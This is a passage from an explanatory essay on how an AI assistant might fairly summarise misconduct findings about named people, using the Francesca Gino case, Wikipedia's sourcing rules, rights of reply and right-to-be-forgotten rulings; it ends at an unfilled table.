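The rule's great advantage is that one person can't win a dispute by writing more. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told Lawfare, a publication about law and security, that 10,000 bots could post similar claims on social media, but "That's going to get you nowhere in Wikipedia." If Gino published another thousand pages on her website, they would add no weight to her view unless independent writers covered them, because they would still be one interested party's account.

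The amount of independent coverage still matters, however, so someone with money has a reason to hire a publicist. Mandel's interview with Slate shows how easily people can turn their own statements into citable sources. Her statement was true and harmless, but a publicist can arrange a similar interview for a client who is lying, and the client's claims will then appear under a newspaper's name. The five conditions for self-published material wouldn't exclude those claims, because a newspaper published them. An assistant needs to notice whether the reporter checked a claim or only quoted it.

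People can also get coverage removed. According to Wikipedia's page on topics to avoid, Portuguese courts ordered the removal of certain information from the Portuguese and English articles about the businessman Caesar DePaço in August 2025. An assistant that relied on Wikipedia alone would omit the same information. It shouldn't assume there is nothing to report just because an article contains nothing negative.

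For most people there is very little coverage to follow. Gino has had years of press attention, but someone a local tribunal ruled against may have had only one short news report, perhaps written from a press release. Britta Gustafson (2026), an editor for 25 years, defended Wikipedia's rules in *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, but conceded that "second-tier articles" don't consistently get robust attention from editors, and that many moderately controversial ones have glaring gaps in sourcing and neutrality.

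Wikipedia can leave out facts that have little independent coverage, but an assistant often can't. Suppose a patient asks whether the licensing board has ever disciplined their dentist, and the board's public register shows a suspension that no newspaper reported. Under Wikipedia's rules an editor would omit the suspension, but an assistant that did so would be withholding the answer to a direct question and could harm the patient. The assistant should report what the register shows, name the register, and make sure it has the right dentist.

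Plentiful coverage can also rest on a single source. In a Wikipedia discussion (2025), an editor checking the article on Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, reported finding claims that the cited sources didn't support. Reliable outlets had published the same claims, but only after Wikipedia did, so the editor suspected that the outlets had copied them. If so, citing those outlets would mean using Wikipedia as evidence for itself. The living persons policy warns editors about such loops. Chatbots make them harder to spot, since a reporter may now get a claim from an assistant that got it from Wikipedia.

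The Gino coverage has a milder version of this problem, since reporters checked the proceedings but rarely the spreadsheets. An assistant can use the press to establish what Harvard and the judge did. But 50 articles describing Data Colada's analysis all rely on the same analysis, so their number shouldn't make the assistant more confident that someone altered the data.

Newspapers also tend to write most about an accusation when it is new. If a newspaper puts an arrest on its front page and the acquittal in a paragraph on page 12, an assistant that copies those proportions will repeat the unfairness. So it should always give the latest outcome, however little the press covered it.

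Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, who left in 2002, makes a broader objection. He argues that editors have made neutrality depend on first deciding which sources are reliable, and that people with different worldviews disagree sharply about which ones are. In June 2026 Wikipedia banned him for urging his followers on X to support his campaign to change the rules.

Sanger is right that the choice of sources comes first. An assistant has to make that choice too, because its search engine has to rank pages somehow. According to SAN's summary of Wikipedia's explanation, editors mostly rejected the right-wing sites he complains about because they had poor journalistic standards or regularly presented opinion as fact. Editors have also classed Rolling Stone's politics coverage as unreliable. Sanger's objection hardly matters in Gino's case, since whether Harvard revoked her tenure doesn't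 depend on anyone's politics, but it would matter a great deal for a politician convicted by a court that half the country distrusts.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia shows what can happen when a model chooses the sources. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia in October 2025, and its Grok model writes the articles. The following month, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech published a comparison with Wikipedia. They found that much of Grokipedia's text derived from Wikipedia, although its articles were much longer. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to sites such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Infowars, which promotes conspiracy theories.

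Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result when they used quality ratings from outside scholars, so the finding doesn't depend only on Wikipedia's own list, which Sanger might object to as a way of judging Grokipedia. Stormfront would also be hard to defend under any list. Copying Wikipedia's text evidently doesn't bring its standards for sources, so a developer who wants an assistant to follow due weight has to build in the choice of sources separately.

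Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher, said on a Lawfare podcast that Grokipedia was not getting frequent updates, that its operators hadn't announced this, and that others continued to treat it as reputable. This could badly mislead someone asking about Gino, because an article last updated in October 2026 would still describe her as preparing for the trial that the judge's ruling cancelled.

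### The resulting summary of the Gino case

Due weight brings in two things that the summary based on formal findings left out. Data Colada's accusations appear because newspapers reported them, even though an editor couldn't cite the blog itself. So does the rarity of Harvard's decision to revoke her tenure, which reporters emphasised. Lessig's detailed arguments about receipts and copied cells seem to have had much less independent coverage, so they get no space in an answer this short:

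> Francesca Gino is a behavioural scientist and former Harvard Business School professor known for her research on dishonesty. In 2023 the blog Data Colada alleged that four of her papers contained falsified data, and a Harvard investigation found that she had committed research misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, the first time it had done so in about 80 years. Gino denies the misconduct and sued Harvard and the bloggers. A federal judge dismissed her defamation claims in 2024 and rejected her remaining claims in November 2026, without deciding whether she had falsified data.

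## The view that the accused must be given a reply

Wikipedia's editors can report a denial once somebody else has published it, but a reporter has to ask for one. On this view, an assistant that repeats an accusation should put the person's answer beside it, even if the answer looks weak or few newspapers covered it.

On this view, it's unfair to criticise people in front of an audience without letting them answer to the same audience. Asking the accused for a reply also catches mistakes, because they often know things the reporter doesn't. The British broadcaster Channel 4 tells its programme makers that fairness and accuracy go "hand-in-hand".

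In 2014, Rolling Stone published a student's account of a gang rape during a party at a University of Virginia fraternity house. It later retracted the article and asked Columbia Journalism School what had gone wrong. Sheila Coronel, Steve Coll and Derek Kravitz reported in 2015 that the writer had asked the fraternity to comment on rape allegations without giving the details. After publication, the fraternity said it had held no such event that weekend. It would probably have said so before publication if the writer had given it the details.

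Readers also learn from a reply that the matter is in dispute. They can't work that out from the accusation. As one of Wikipedia's essays on denials argues, they tend to take a missing denial as an admission.

### What the duty requires

Under the fairness code of Ofcom (2017), the UK broadcasting regulator, people whom a programme accuses of wrongdoing should normally get "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". According to Ofcom's *Guidance notes on Section Seven* (2021), they need enough information about the programme's arguments and evidence to answer properly. The programme should then represent the substance of their answer fairly, but doesn't normally have to reproduce it in full.

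A person can't stop the programme by refusing to take part. The broadcaster has to make clear that the person chose not to appear, and give their explanation if leaving it out would be unfair. A broadcaster that skips one of these steps breaches the code only if someone is treated unfairly as a result.

The BBC presumes that anyone it accuses of "wrongdoing, iniquity or incompetence" should have a right of reply. Its guidance on this, updated in June 2025, accompanies editorial guidelines under which journalists should describe the allegations in enough detail, set a fair deadline and keep a record of the request. The reply should normally go out in the same programme as the allegation.

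American journalists have a similar duty, though nobody can enforce it. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) told them to "diligently seek" the people they cover and let them respond to criticism or allegations. The society's members approved a new version in October 2026, with 93% in favour. According to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), the changes cover fairness in reporting on allegations, among other subjects. A draft quoted in CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) held journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used", so under that wording a newspaper couldn't excuse a one-sided AI summary by blaming the software.

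None of these codes requires equal space, which would be unworkable. "She falsified data in four papers" is six words, and the complaint Gino filed in July 2025 is 91 pages. The accused can expect a fair account of their main point, which takes some care to choose. A reader learns much more from Gino's claim that accidental copying in a spreadsheet produced the changed values than from the kind of colourful quotation reporters like, such as her lawyer's remark that the investigation was "a charade".

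### Legal rights of reply

Some countries require a reply by law. Brazil's constitution guarantees a right of reply in proportion to the offence. A 2015 statute gives people 60 days to request a reply and requires the outlet to run it with the same prominence and size as the original. In 2020 a judge applied the right to Brazil's government, ordering it to post a letter from the Waimiri-Atroari, an Indigenous people, on official websites for 30 days. They had objected to what they considered racist rhetoric from President Jair Bolsonaro in a dispute over a power line through their land.

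Brazil has also ratified the Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights*. Article 14 gives anyone injured by "inaccurate or offensive statements" in a legally regulated medium the right to reply or make a correction in the same outlet. Publishing the reply doesn't release the outlet from other legal liability.

Costa Rica asked whether people could enforce this right. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in *Enforceability of the Right to Reply or Correction* (1986) that countries bound by the treaty must make the right effective, through new laws if necessary. Under the treaty, each country decides the details, including how much space a reply gets and how soon it must appear.

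The European Union's rule is narrower. Article 28 of its Audiovisual Media Services Directive applies when a television programme has damaged someone's legitimate interests, especially their reputation, by asserting incorrect facts. Member states must give that person a right of reply or an equivalent remedy. A broadcaster can refuse a reply that is unjustified, would break the law or would expose the broadcaster to a lawsuit.

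German press law allows a reply only to factual statements, and the person asking for one doesn't have to prove the newspaper wrong. The newspaper prints the reply as that person's own account and can add that it stands by its story. An assistant does something similar when it writes "she denies this", because it vouches only for the fact that she denies it.

The main argument for these laws is that a libel case is slow and expensive. By the time someone wins, readers have forgotten the article but still have the impression it left. A reply reaches roughly the same readers within days, and nobody has to remove anything. Gino's defamation claims failed after 13 months, and the ruling did not resolve the questions about the data.

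### Miami Herald v. Tornillo

The United States has refused to impose such a duty on newspapers. Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' union in Miami, ran for the Florida House of Representatives in 1972. The Miami Herald published editorials against him and wouldn't print his replies. Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply free of charge, as prominently as the attack and at up to the same length.

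When the case reached the Supreme Court in 1974, Tornillo's side argued that a free press no longer guaranteed a variety of views. Infoplease's *Miami Herald Publishing Company v. Tornillo (1974)* recounts that it had become harder and more expensive to start a newspaper or to get a minority opinion to the public. A candidate criticised by the only large paper in town had no comparable place to reply. The law's supporters thought a reply in the same paper was a modest remedy because it did not stop the paper from printing anything.

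In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted much of this history but unanimously struck the law down. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that ordering a newspaper to print something restricts it much as forbidding it to print something does. Replies cost money and take up space that the editor would have used for other things. Editors might also avoid the trouble by writing less about candidates, which would leave voters less informed.

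According to the official summary reproduced on the University of Oregon's *J385* course page, Burger's last reason was that the law intruded on editors' choice of what to print, so it would have failed even if replies had cost nothing and displaced no other material. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who filed a brief in the case, admitted in a memoir quoted by FIRE's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* that voters "might have had more information" under the law.

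Broadcasters had less freedom. In 1969 the Supreme Court had upheld federal fairness rules for broadcasters. If a station aired a personal attack, it had to notify the person attacked within a week, send a transcript and offer airtime for a response. The personal attack rule lasted until 2000.

Tornillo limits what a legislature can order, but a developer can still choose to include replies. Burger's point about space hardly applies to a chatbot, which can easily add half a sentence without displacing an article. His worry that editors would avoid controversy does apply. If the assistant must look up and summarise a reply every time it mentions a finding, a cautious developer may have it decline to discuss people who dispute findings at all. A patient asking about a suspended dentist would then not be told about the suspension. The duty to include a reply should therefore be light enough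 that it never becomes a reason to leave the finding out.

### An assistant that contacts nobody

Legislators and editors designed these duties for a reporter who can contact people. An assistant answers in seconds and contacts nobody. It also writes a new answer for each user, so there is no fixed article to which anyone could later add a reply.

Ofcom has begun to deal with part of this problem. Its draft *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), which it put out for consultation in July, would extend the fairness practices for programmes to the BBC's online text where relevant. The BBC would have to take account of the "personalised and interactive nature" of what people see online. The draft doesn't cover chatbots run by other companies.

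In place of a phone call, an assistant can use whatever the accused has already published. Gino's personal website is the right source for her answer to the finding, because nobody is better placed to give it, although the first two views gave the site little weight. Lessig's exhibit can also count, because Gino filed it as part of her own case. His podcast can't stand in for her reply, because it is a friend's opinion of the dispute.

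A published answer can substitute for asking the accused only if it addresses the accusation that the assistant is repeating. Gino's does, because she has seen the committee's report and responded to it in detail. But if an assistant pieced together a new accusation, for example from an odd pattern in one of her other papers, there would be no answer to report because nobody had put the accusation to her. A reporter would have to ask her before publishing, but an assistant can't, so it should repeat only accusations that someone has already put to the person.

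The accused is owed only one reply to each accusation, however much they publish. Gino has answered the misconduct finding on her website, on LinkedIn, in a letter to colleagues and in court filings. A reporter who received all of that would still summarise it in a sentence or two, and an assistant should do the same. More posts would change the summary only if one of them contained a better answer. This encourages the accused to improve the summary by being clearer or more specific, which is much better than encouraging repetition.

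Each accusation in a summary does require a reply, whichever side makes it. If the summary mentions Harvard's claim that Gino fabricated a dataset, it has to add that she denies it. If it mentions her claim that Harvard discriminated against her because of her sex, it must also give Harvard's reply. A four-sentence summary has room for few of these exchanges, so it is better to mention fewer accusations and cover each one properly.

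Replies often accuse somebody else, as both of Gino's explanations to the committee did. If the assistant repeated either explanation about an identifiable person, it would be making a new accusation, which that person would have a right to answer. The assistant can usually avoid this by including only the part of the reply about the accused. "She says the errors were innocent" is a fair summary that blames nobody. Similarly, if a convicted attacker says his victim lied, the assistant can write "he denies it", which conveys his position without repeating the accusation against her.

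An assistant that has run one search should write that it found no public response. "Gino did not respond" implies that somebody asked her. The school's confidentiality rule kept Gino quiet during the investigation, so anyone who took her silence for a lack of answers would have been wrong. Ofcom's practice on people who don't appear fits her situation well, because it would have been unfair to mention her silence without the reason for it.

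A reply that has been taken down is also hard to summarise. Gino removed her web post about the supposedly correct dataset but hasn't withdrawn the claim. When someone withdraws a response, Ofcom doesn't require the broadcaster to air it, but the programme must still reflect any material facts about the person's position if leaving them out would be unfair. An assistant could likewise stop quoting the post as Gino's current answer but still record that she denies fabricating the file.

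The largest weakness of this view is that many accused people have published nothing. A reporter would telephone the dentist or write to the man in prison. An assistant that relies on websites will find polished replies from people who can afford a lawyer and none from anyone else. It can partly remedy this by looking for the accused person's side in the finding itself. Judges normally set out the losing side's case before rejecting it, and the Harvard committee recorded Gino's explanations in its report. This doesn't work for a default judgment, because the defendant never put forward a case.

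Developers could also ask people for replies in advance. In August 2007 Google News began accepting comments from people mentioned in news stories. It checked who had sent each comment and displayed it next to the story, but the feature didn't last. A similar scheme for assistants would help people without websites, but the company running it would have to check a vast number of identities, and public relations firms would probably be the most eager to use it.

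### What readers make of a denial

The case for a reply assumes that readers understand it roughly as intended. Experiments suggest that they often don't.

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed students headlines about people they didn't know and asked for their impressions of each person. Some headlines made an accusation outright, some turned it into a question ("Is Bob Talbert Linked With Mafia?"), some denied it, and some were neutral, such as one announcing the person's arrival in town. The questions damaged students' impressions nearly as much as the outright accusations. The denials did less damage, but still left students with a worse impression than the neutral headlines.

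This is an argument against raising an accusation only to deny it. If a user asks what Bob Talbert does for a living, and the one investigation of him found nothing, the assistant shouldn't mention the Mafia. The argument applies much less to Gino, because any short answer about her will include the finding whether or not it also includes her denial. The students were also reading isolated headlines about strangers, whereas someone who asks whether Gino faked her data has clearly heard the accusation already.

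Emily Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, tested whether a false accusation still affects people's opinions after they believe a correction. In one experiment, some participants read that a fictional political candidate had taken campaign money from a convicted felon, others read the same claim followed immediately by a correction, and a third group never saw the claim. Those who read the correction generally believed it, but they still liked the candidate less than the third group did. Thorson suggests that this is partly a lingering emotional reaction and partly reasoning, since people may decide that a candidate who attracts one false accusation has probably done something else wrong.

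A denial by the accused is weaker than Thorson's correction, because readers know the accused has a reason to deny the charge. So a reply probably does little to repair the reputation of someone falsely accused. This weakens one hope behind the right of reply, but not the case for telling readers that a dispute exists. It also makes the wording of the accusation more important than the wording of the denial. An assistant that writes "Gino faked her data" when it should have written "a committee found" can't rely on her denial in the next sentence to undo the damage.

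The opposite danger is that readers give a reply too much weight. Derek Koehler (2016) studied this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He used questions on which a panel of economists had voted. The economists nearly all agreed on some questions and were split on others. Every participant saw the full vote count, and half also read a comment from one expert on each side.

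Although they could see the vote count the whole time, the people who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists overall and were worse at telling the settled questions from the open ones. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy on the settled questions.

An assistant could easily recreate the conditions of Koehler's experiment by accident if it reported that two Harvard committees found against Gino, then gave one argument from the second committee and one from Lessig. The arguments are more vivid than the number of committees, so readers may well think the two sides are evenly matched. Introducing Lessig as "a Harvard law professor" would make this worse by presenting an advocate as a second expert. A plain denial from Gino is less risky, since readers can see whose side she is on. However, Koehler tested disagreements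 between experts about policy, so the size of the effect for an accused person's denial is unknown.

### AI summaries

Newer research on AI summaries is mostly relevant to where the reply should appear. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits. To meet the duty, a developer therefore has to put Gino's denial in the text of the answer, because almost nobody would read it if the answer only cited her website in a footnote.

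Models can also drop the wording that makes a reply fair. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared ten language models' 4,900 summaries of scientific texts with the originals and with summaries written by people. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as the human ones to turn a limited result into a broad claim. The texts were about science, not misconduct, but dropping "the committee found" from a sentence about Gino would be the same kind of mistake.

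Attribution was also a weak point in news answers. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers from four assistants. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. Current models are far stronger, so those percentages are probably out of date. Developers should still check for both errors, because misattributing a finding or a denial can be enough to make a summary unfair.

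These studies measured what assistants wrote and what people clicked. They didn't test what readers believed about an accused person afterwards, so the advice for assistants has to be based on the older experiments with headlines and articles.

Overall, the evidence supports including the denial whenever the accusation appears, in one sentence at most. The denial belongs directly after the finding it answers, because some users won't read to the end of a long answer, and those who see the denial first won't yet know what is being denied.

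### Replies that a hearing has already rejected

One objection is that the formal process already gave the accused a chance to reply, so an AI assistant has no reason to give them another each time someone asks about the case. The Harvard committee interviewed Gino, considered her explanations and rejected them. Craig Wright spent nine days in the witness box.

The assistant should still include Gino's reply, because the committee heard it and the user hasn't. But it should also say briefly that the first committee looked for evidence of honest error and found none that persuaded it. If the assistant writes only that she blames innocent errors, her explanation looks new and unanswered. This matters even more with Wright, because "Wright says the documents are genuine" would badly mislead anyone who didn't also learn that a judge had found them to be forgeries.

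However, this view offers no good way to tell a strong reply from a weak one. Ofcom's practices would give both Gino and Wright a fair summary of what they say, even though a reader with the files could test her point about copied cells and a court rejected almost all of his account. Adding the body's response helps only if the body considered the point in dispute. If it didn't, someone has to judge whether the reply is any good, and journalists' codes leave that to the editor.

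### The resulting summary of the Gino case

The denial moves up to follow the first finding directly, and it now includes the substance of her answer. The accusations that she and Harvard have since made against each other are left out, because each would need its own reply:

> Francesca Gino is a behavioural scientist and former Harvard Business School professor. A committee at the school found in 2023 that she had committed research misconduct. Gino denies falsifying data and says innocent errors, such as accidental copying in a spreadsheet, explain some of the changes to the data. The committee found no persuasive evidence of honest error. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after a second committee also found against her. In November 2026 a federal judge rejected her remaining claims against Harvard without deciding whether she had falsified data. She has asked the judge to reconsider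 part of that ruling.

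## The view that some findings should fade or go unnamed

A right of reply is no help to someone who admits the finding and wants people to stop bringing it up. Suppose a court fined a woman for shoplifting when she was 19. She is now 45, and a landlord asks an assistant who she is. Nobody disputes the fine, but she might still lose the flat because of it, and it is almost no guide to whether she will pay the rent. On this view, the assistant should leave it out.

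The general argument is that a true finding can do harm out of proportion to its value to the public, especially if the person is private, the matter is minor or the finding is old. Other people also benefit when someone who has served a sentence can find work and a home. The court can keep its file and the newspaper its archive, as long as the finding no longer comes up whenever somebody searches for the person's name.

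### Name searches and archives

To find an old court report in a newspaper archive, people used to have to know which newspaper had printed it and roughly when. Few would go to that trouble over a prospective tenant, but with a search engine they can now find the report using only the tenant's name.

The leading case concerned Mario Costeja González, whom a Spanish newspaper had named in announcements of a property auction held to recover social security debts. Sixteen years later, the announcements were in the paper's online archive and Google listed them for anyone who searched for his name, so he wanted the links removed.

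In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a man could in principle make Google remove links to newspaper announcements about him from the results for his name. The judges reasoned that searching for a name gives any user a "structured overview" of the person, connecting scattered facts that would otherwise be very hard to piece together. A search result can therefore intrude on someone's privacy more than the page it links to. The newspaper could lawfully keep the announcements online, and other search terms could still lead to them. Removing a page only from the results for a person's name is called de-referencing.

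The court added that accurate information can become "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant" over time. The person doesn't have to prove that the link harms them. Their privacy normally outweighs the public's interest in finding the information by searching their name, but the public's interest can prevail if, for example, they play a role in public life.

The reasoning applies even more strongly to an assistant, because it writes the overview that Google left users to assemble from a list of links. A debt that few users would have noticed in the seventh link can become one sentence of a four-sentence summary. But while a search engine can only show or hide a link, an assistant can use a page and leave out one detail, or give the detail with its date.

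### Old proceedings and disputed claims

In *GC and Others v CNIL* (Case C-136/17, 2019), the CJEU considered links to sensitive information, including reports of criminal proceedings. EU law restricts the use of data about offences, and the court held that these restrictions cover reports of an investigation or trial even if the person was never shown to have committed the offence.

When someone asks Google to remove a link to an outdated report of this kind, Google has to consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended and how long ago it happened. It also has to consider the person's public role and past conduct, the public's interest at the time of the request, and how the publication affects the person.

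Even if Google may keep the link, it must arrange the results so that the overall picture "reflects the current legal position", with pages about that position first. An acquittal, for example, must appear above reports of the charge. Google must do this no later than when the person asks. An assistant has less excuse for waiting, because it writes a new answer every time and can begin with the outcome.

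The CJEU's press release *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) describes the case most relevant to rebuttals. Two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove articles that criticised the group's investment model, which they said contained false claims. Google refused, partly because it didn't know whether the articles were accurate. An AI company is in the same position when it receives a letter from someone who disputes a finding.

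In *TU and RE v Google* (Case C-460/20, 2022), the CJEU ruled that the person making the request must show that the information, or more than a minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to supply only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need to get a court judgment against the publisher first. Ulgen (2023) writes in *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)* that Google must check the merits of the request but has no obligation to investigate the facts.

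What happens next depends on the evidence:

- If it makes the inaccuracy obvious, Google must remove the link.
- If the person has a court decision against the publisher that finds the information inaccurate, even provisionally, Google must also remove the link.
- If the inaccuracy isn't obvious and there is no such decision, Google may keep the link, and the person can go to a regulator or a court.
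- If Google learns of legal proceedings about the accuracy of the page, it must warn users that they exist.

The CJEU gave two reasons for not making Google investigate. The work would go beyond what anyone can reasonably expect of a search engine, and Google might avoid it by removing links almost automatically, so the public would lose information it needs. The judges also distinguished facts from opinions, since nobody can prove an opinion false. Panopticon's *Erasure requests* (2022), a barrister's note on the case, adds that an error in a relatively minor part of the coverage isn't enough to have a link removed.

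Suppose Gino's lawyers sent an AI company her 91-page complaint and asked that its assistant stop mentioning the misconduct finding. Under this division of the burden, the complaint's length would make no difference. The company would check whether anything in it showed that a statement by the assistant was obviously false. The complaint couldn't disprove "A Harvard committee found that she had committed misconduct", which is true whatever happened to the data. Lessig's argument about copied cells directly contradicts "Gino falsified data", but she would probably lose on that statement too, because the point is disputed and any error isn't obvious. If a decision overturned the finding, the company should act on it at once.

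The court's first reason is weaker for an AI company, because its model can read 91 pages very quickly, but the second is just as strong. A company that fears lawsuits may find it cheaper to remove a person from its answers than to check what those answers say about them, and then any lawyer's letter would be enough to get someone removed.

The two managers also objected to small photographs of themselves in Google's image results. The CJEU said that Google must judge such a photograph by what it conveys in the results, including any text directly beside it, and not by the article it came from. A sentence in an assistant's answer should be judged the same way. If a fair article reports a regulator's finding and then explains that the regulator withdrew it, an assistant that repeats only the finding has still written something unfair.

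These CJEU cases concerned search engines, but people already send similar requests to AI companies. In *AI Right to Be Forgotten*, a guide on a public relations trade site, van Lynden (2026) says Europeans can ask OpenAI, Google and others to stop repeating delisted stories.

### Two businessmen with old convictions

In England, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 lets many convictions become "spent" after a waiting period. The law then treats the person, with some exceptions, as if they had never committed the offence. The waiting period depends on the length of the sentence and the offender's age, not on the type of offence, and convictions with the longest sentences never become spent.

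In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), the judge, Mark Warby, heard claims from two businessmen who wanted Google to stop linking their names to reports of their spent convictions. He kept their identities hidden because naming them would have defeated the purpose of their claims.

The first man, NT1, had played a leading role in a property business that dealt with the public. In the late 1990s he received a four-year sentence for conspiracy to account falsely. A sentence that long could not become spent until 2014, when Parliament raised the limit to four years.

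Two months after that change, NT1 began dealing with a reputation management firm, which the judgment calls Cleanup. He wanted to push reports of his conviction down the search results. The firm set up a blog and social media pages that praised his flawless professional integrity. In court he first said that he had never seen a blog, then conceded that the firm had sent him the wording.

Warby ruled against NT1, though he saw a risk of circular reasoning here. If Google had no right to show the links, it might be unjust to blame NT1 for trying to bury them. But NT1 could have done that without lying about his integrity. His false claims gave the public a new reason to see the old reports, which corrected them. NT1 was also still in business, dealing with large sums, and he neither accepted his guilt nor gave consistently honest evidence.

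The second man, NT2, had been an executive at a company whose environmental practices attracted protests, some of them criminal. He received death threats, hired investigators to find out who was responsible, and approved their plan to tap phones and hack computers. He pleaded guilty, received a six-month sentence and spent about six weeks in custody.

NT2 had also published material to counter the reports, and had given two press interviews about his conviction. But he hadn't made false claims about himself. He told the court that the crime was "a cataclysmic mistake", and Warby believed him. He now worked in a different field and had school-age children. Warby ordered Google to remove the links from searches on his name, including those to the interviews he had given voluntarily.

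Both men tried to improve their search results, but this counted heavily only against the one who used falsehoods. An assistant could apply the same principle, but unlike Google, it could also retrieve a blog praising NT1's integrity and leave out the praise. It would then need to mention the conviction only if the user asked about his honesty or quoted the blog.

Remorse is much harder to use. It is some evidence that a person won't reoffend, but a wrongly convicted person can't express it without lying. Assistants that kept findings visible for longer when people denied them would be hardest on the innocent. Warby heard both men cross-examined before deciding which was sincere, while an assistant has only their published statements, which a publicist may have written. An assistant should therefore give remorse little weight and look for false statements about facts it can check.

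The two men's lawyers also argued that, under *Google Spain*, privacy starts with an advantage. Warby, the English judge, thought the CJEU was only describing how most cases turn out, and he gave neither side an advantage at the start. The starting point matters a lot to an assistant because it often knows very little about the person. It seems sensible to start in favour of privacy when someone has no public role, and to favour neither side at the start for everyone else.

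### Changing the archive itself

De-referencing leaves the newspaper's page unchanged, but the Belgian courts went further. In 1994 the newspaper Le Soir named the driver, a doctor (Press Gazette, 2023), in a crash that killed two people and injured three. He served his sentence and later obtained legal rehabilitation. After Le Soir put its archive online in 2008, anyone who entered his name in a search engine could easily find the article.

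The doctor went to court, and the Belgian judges ordered the newspaper's publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to remove the name from the online version. Hurbain argued that this violated his freedom of expression, but he lost at the European Court of Human Rights by 12 votes to 5 (Tomlinson, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Hurbain v Belgium*). According to the court's headnote to *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the judges recognised the need to preserve the integrity of press archives. But they noted that the Belgian courts had considered the seriousness of the case, the article's lack of topical, historical or scientific interest, and the fact that the driver wasn't well known.

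An assistant can provide most of the benefit of the Belgian order while leaving the archive unaltered for historians. If a user asks about the crash, it can describe the crash and the conviction without naming the driver. If a user asks about the doctor who was driving, it can leave out the crash.

### Reasons to keep findings visible

British newspaper publishers intervened in the Belgian case to oppose the order. Press Gazette quotes them describing archives as an "essential component of modern-day newsgathering and reporting". Reporters often search for a name because they don't yet know what they are looking for. A minor finding can also become important later, for example if the person runs for office or if two more people make the same complaint.

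Public safety is a stronger reason. Parents choosing a childminder can't easily protect themselves from a risk they have never heard of. Warby accepted that some people who did business with NT1 had a legitimate interest in knowing about his dishonesty. Users also know their own reasons for asking, which a developer can only guess. They can question a statement in an answer, but they are unlikely to notice an omission.

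Privacy claims may also mostly help people with money. NT1 and NT2 had senior barristers and a trial spread over seven days, while the woman with the shoplifting fine would have to fill in a form. NT2 had made tens of millions of pounds by selling his share of the company. By October 2017, Google had received requests to remove almost 1.9 million links. In autumn 2026 a court in Milan found that Google relied too heavily on standardised, automated replies to such requests and ordered it to change its process by 15 November, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*.

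This is a good argument against a system that depends on requests. If an assistant applied the same rule to everybody, the woman would get the same treatment as the businessmen without having to ask. The developer should publish the rule, because otherwise outsiders can't tell what the assistant is leaving out or whether somebody paid for the omission.

### Name filters in ChatGPT

Blocking a person's name is the crudest way to say less about them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when they mentioned "David Mayer", and reporters soon found other names with the same effect. eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024) reproduces a list of five names that OpenAI was still blocking: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. For 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, a reporter typed some of the names into ChatGPT and found that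 it failed even if the name came up mid-conversation.

The cause was a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's answer before it reached the user, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, pointed out that the filter affected only the consumer apps. Developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software could still get answers containing the names, so the filter hadn't changed what the models had learned.

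Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person whose name ChatGPT blocked. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error. In April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had also complained publicly that ChatGPT had defamed him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* described the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats.

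The filter stopped the false claim about Hood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that he was a whistleblower. A student couldn't ask about Zittrain's research on internet governance. The filter also blocked answers about other people who shared one of the names. Such a filter would benefit someone with a true and serious finding against them, because it would hide the finding from every user without anyone weighing the public's interest in it.

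OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer" by the time the list came out in December 2024. Little has become public since about which names AI companies block or why. The requests van Lynden describes are narrower, because they concern particular stories and don't limit what else an assistant can say about the person. A company that blocks a name should tell users that the block is deliberate, because ChatGPT's vague error messages left people guessing.

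### A test for when to say less

An assistant could decide whether to mention a finding by considering four things.

Whether an assistant should mention a finding depends on what the user asked. For example, it should mention a dentist's suspension to a patient who asks about discipline, but not to one who asks about opening hours.

The person's role also matters, especially whether they hold power over others or still do the work in which the misconduct happened. Seriousness is harder to measure. Sentence length is a rough guide, as in the 1974 Act, but fraud matters more in a financial adviser than in a gardener.

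A finding's age should count least when the other three factors all favour disclosure. A surgeon's conviction for assaulting patients still matters after 15 years if the surgeon is still operating. For minor matters, an assistant can reasonably stop volunteering a conviction once it becomes spent.

| The user asks | The assistant finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
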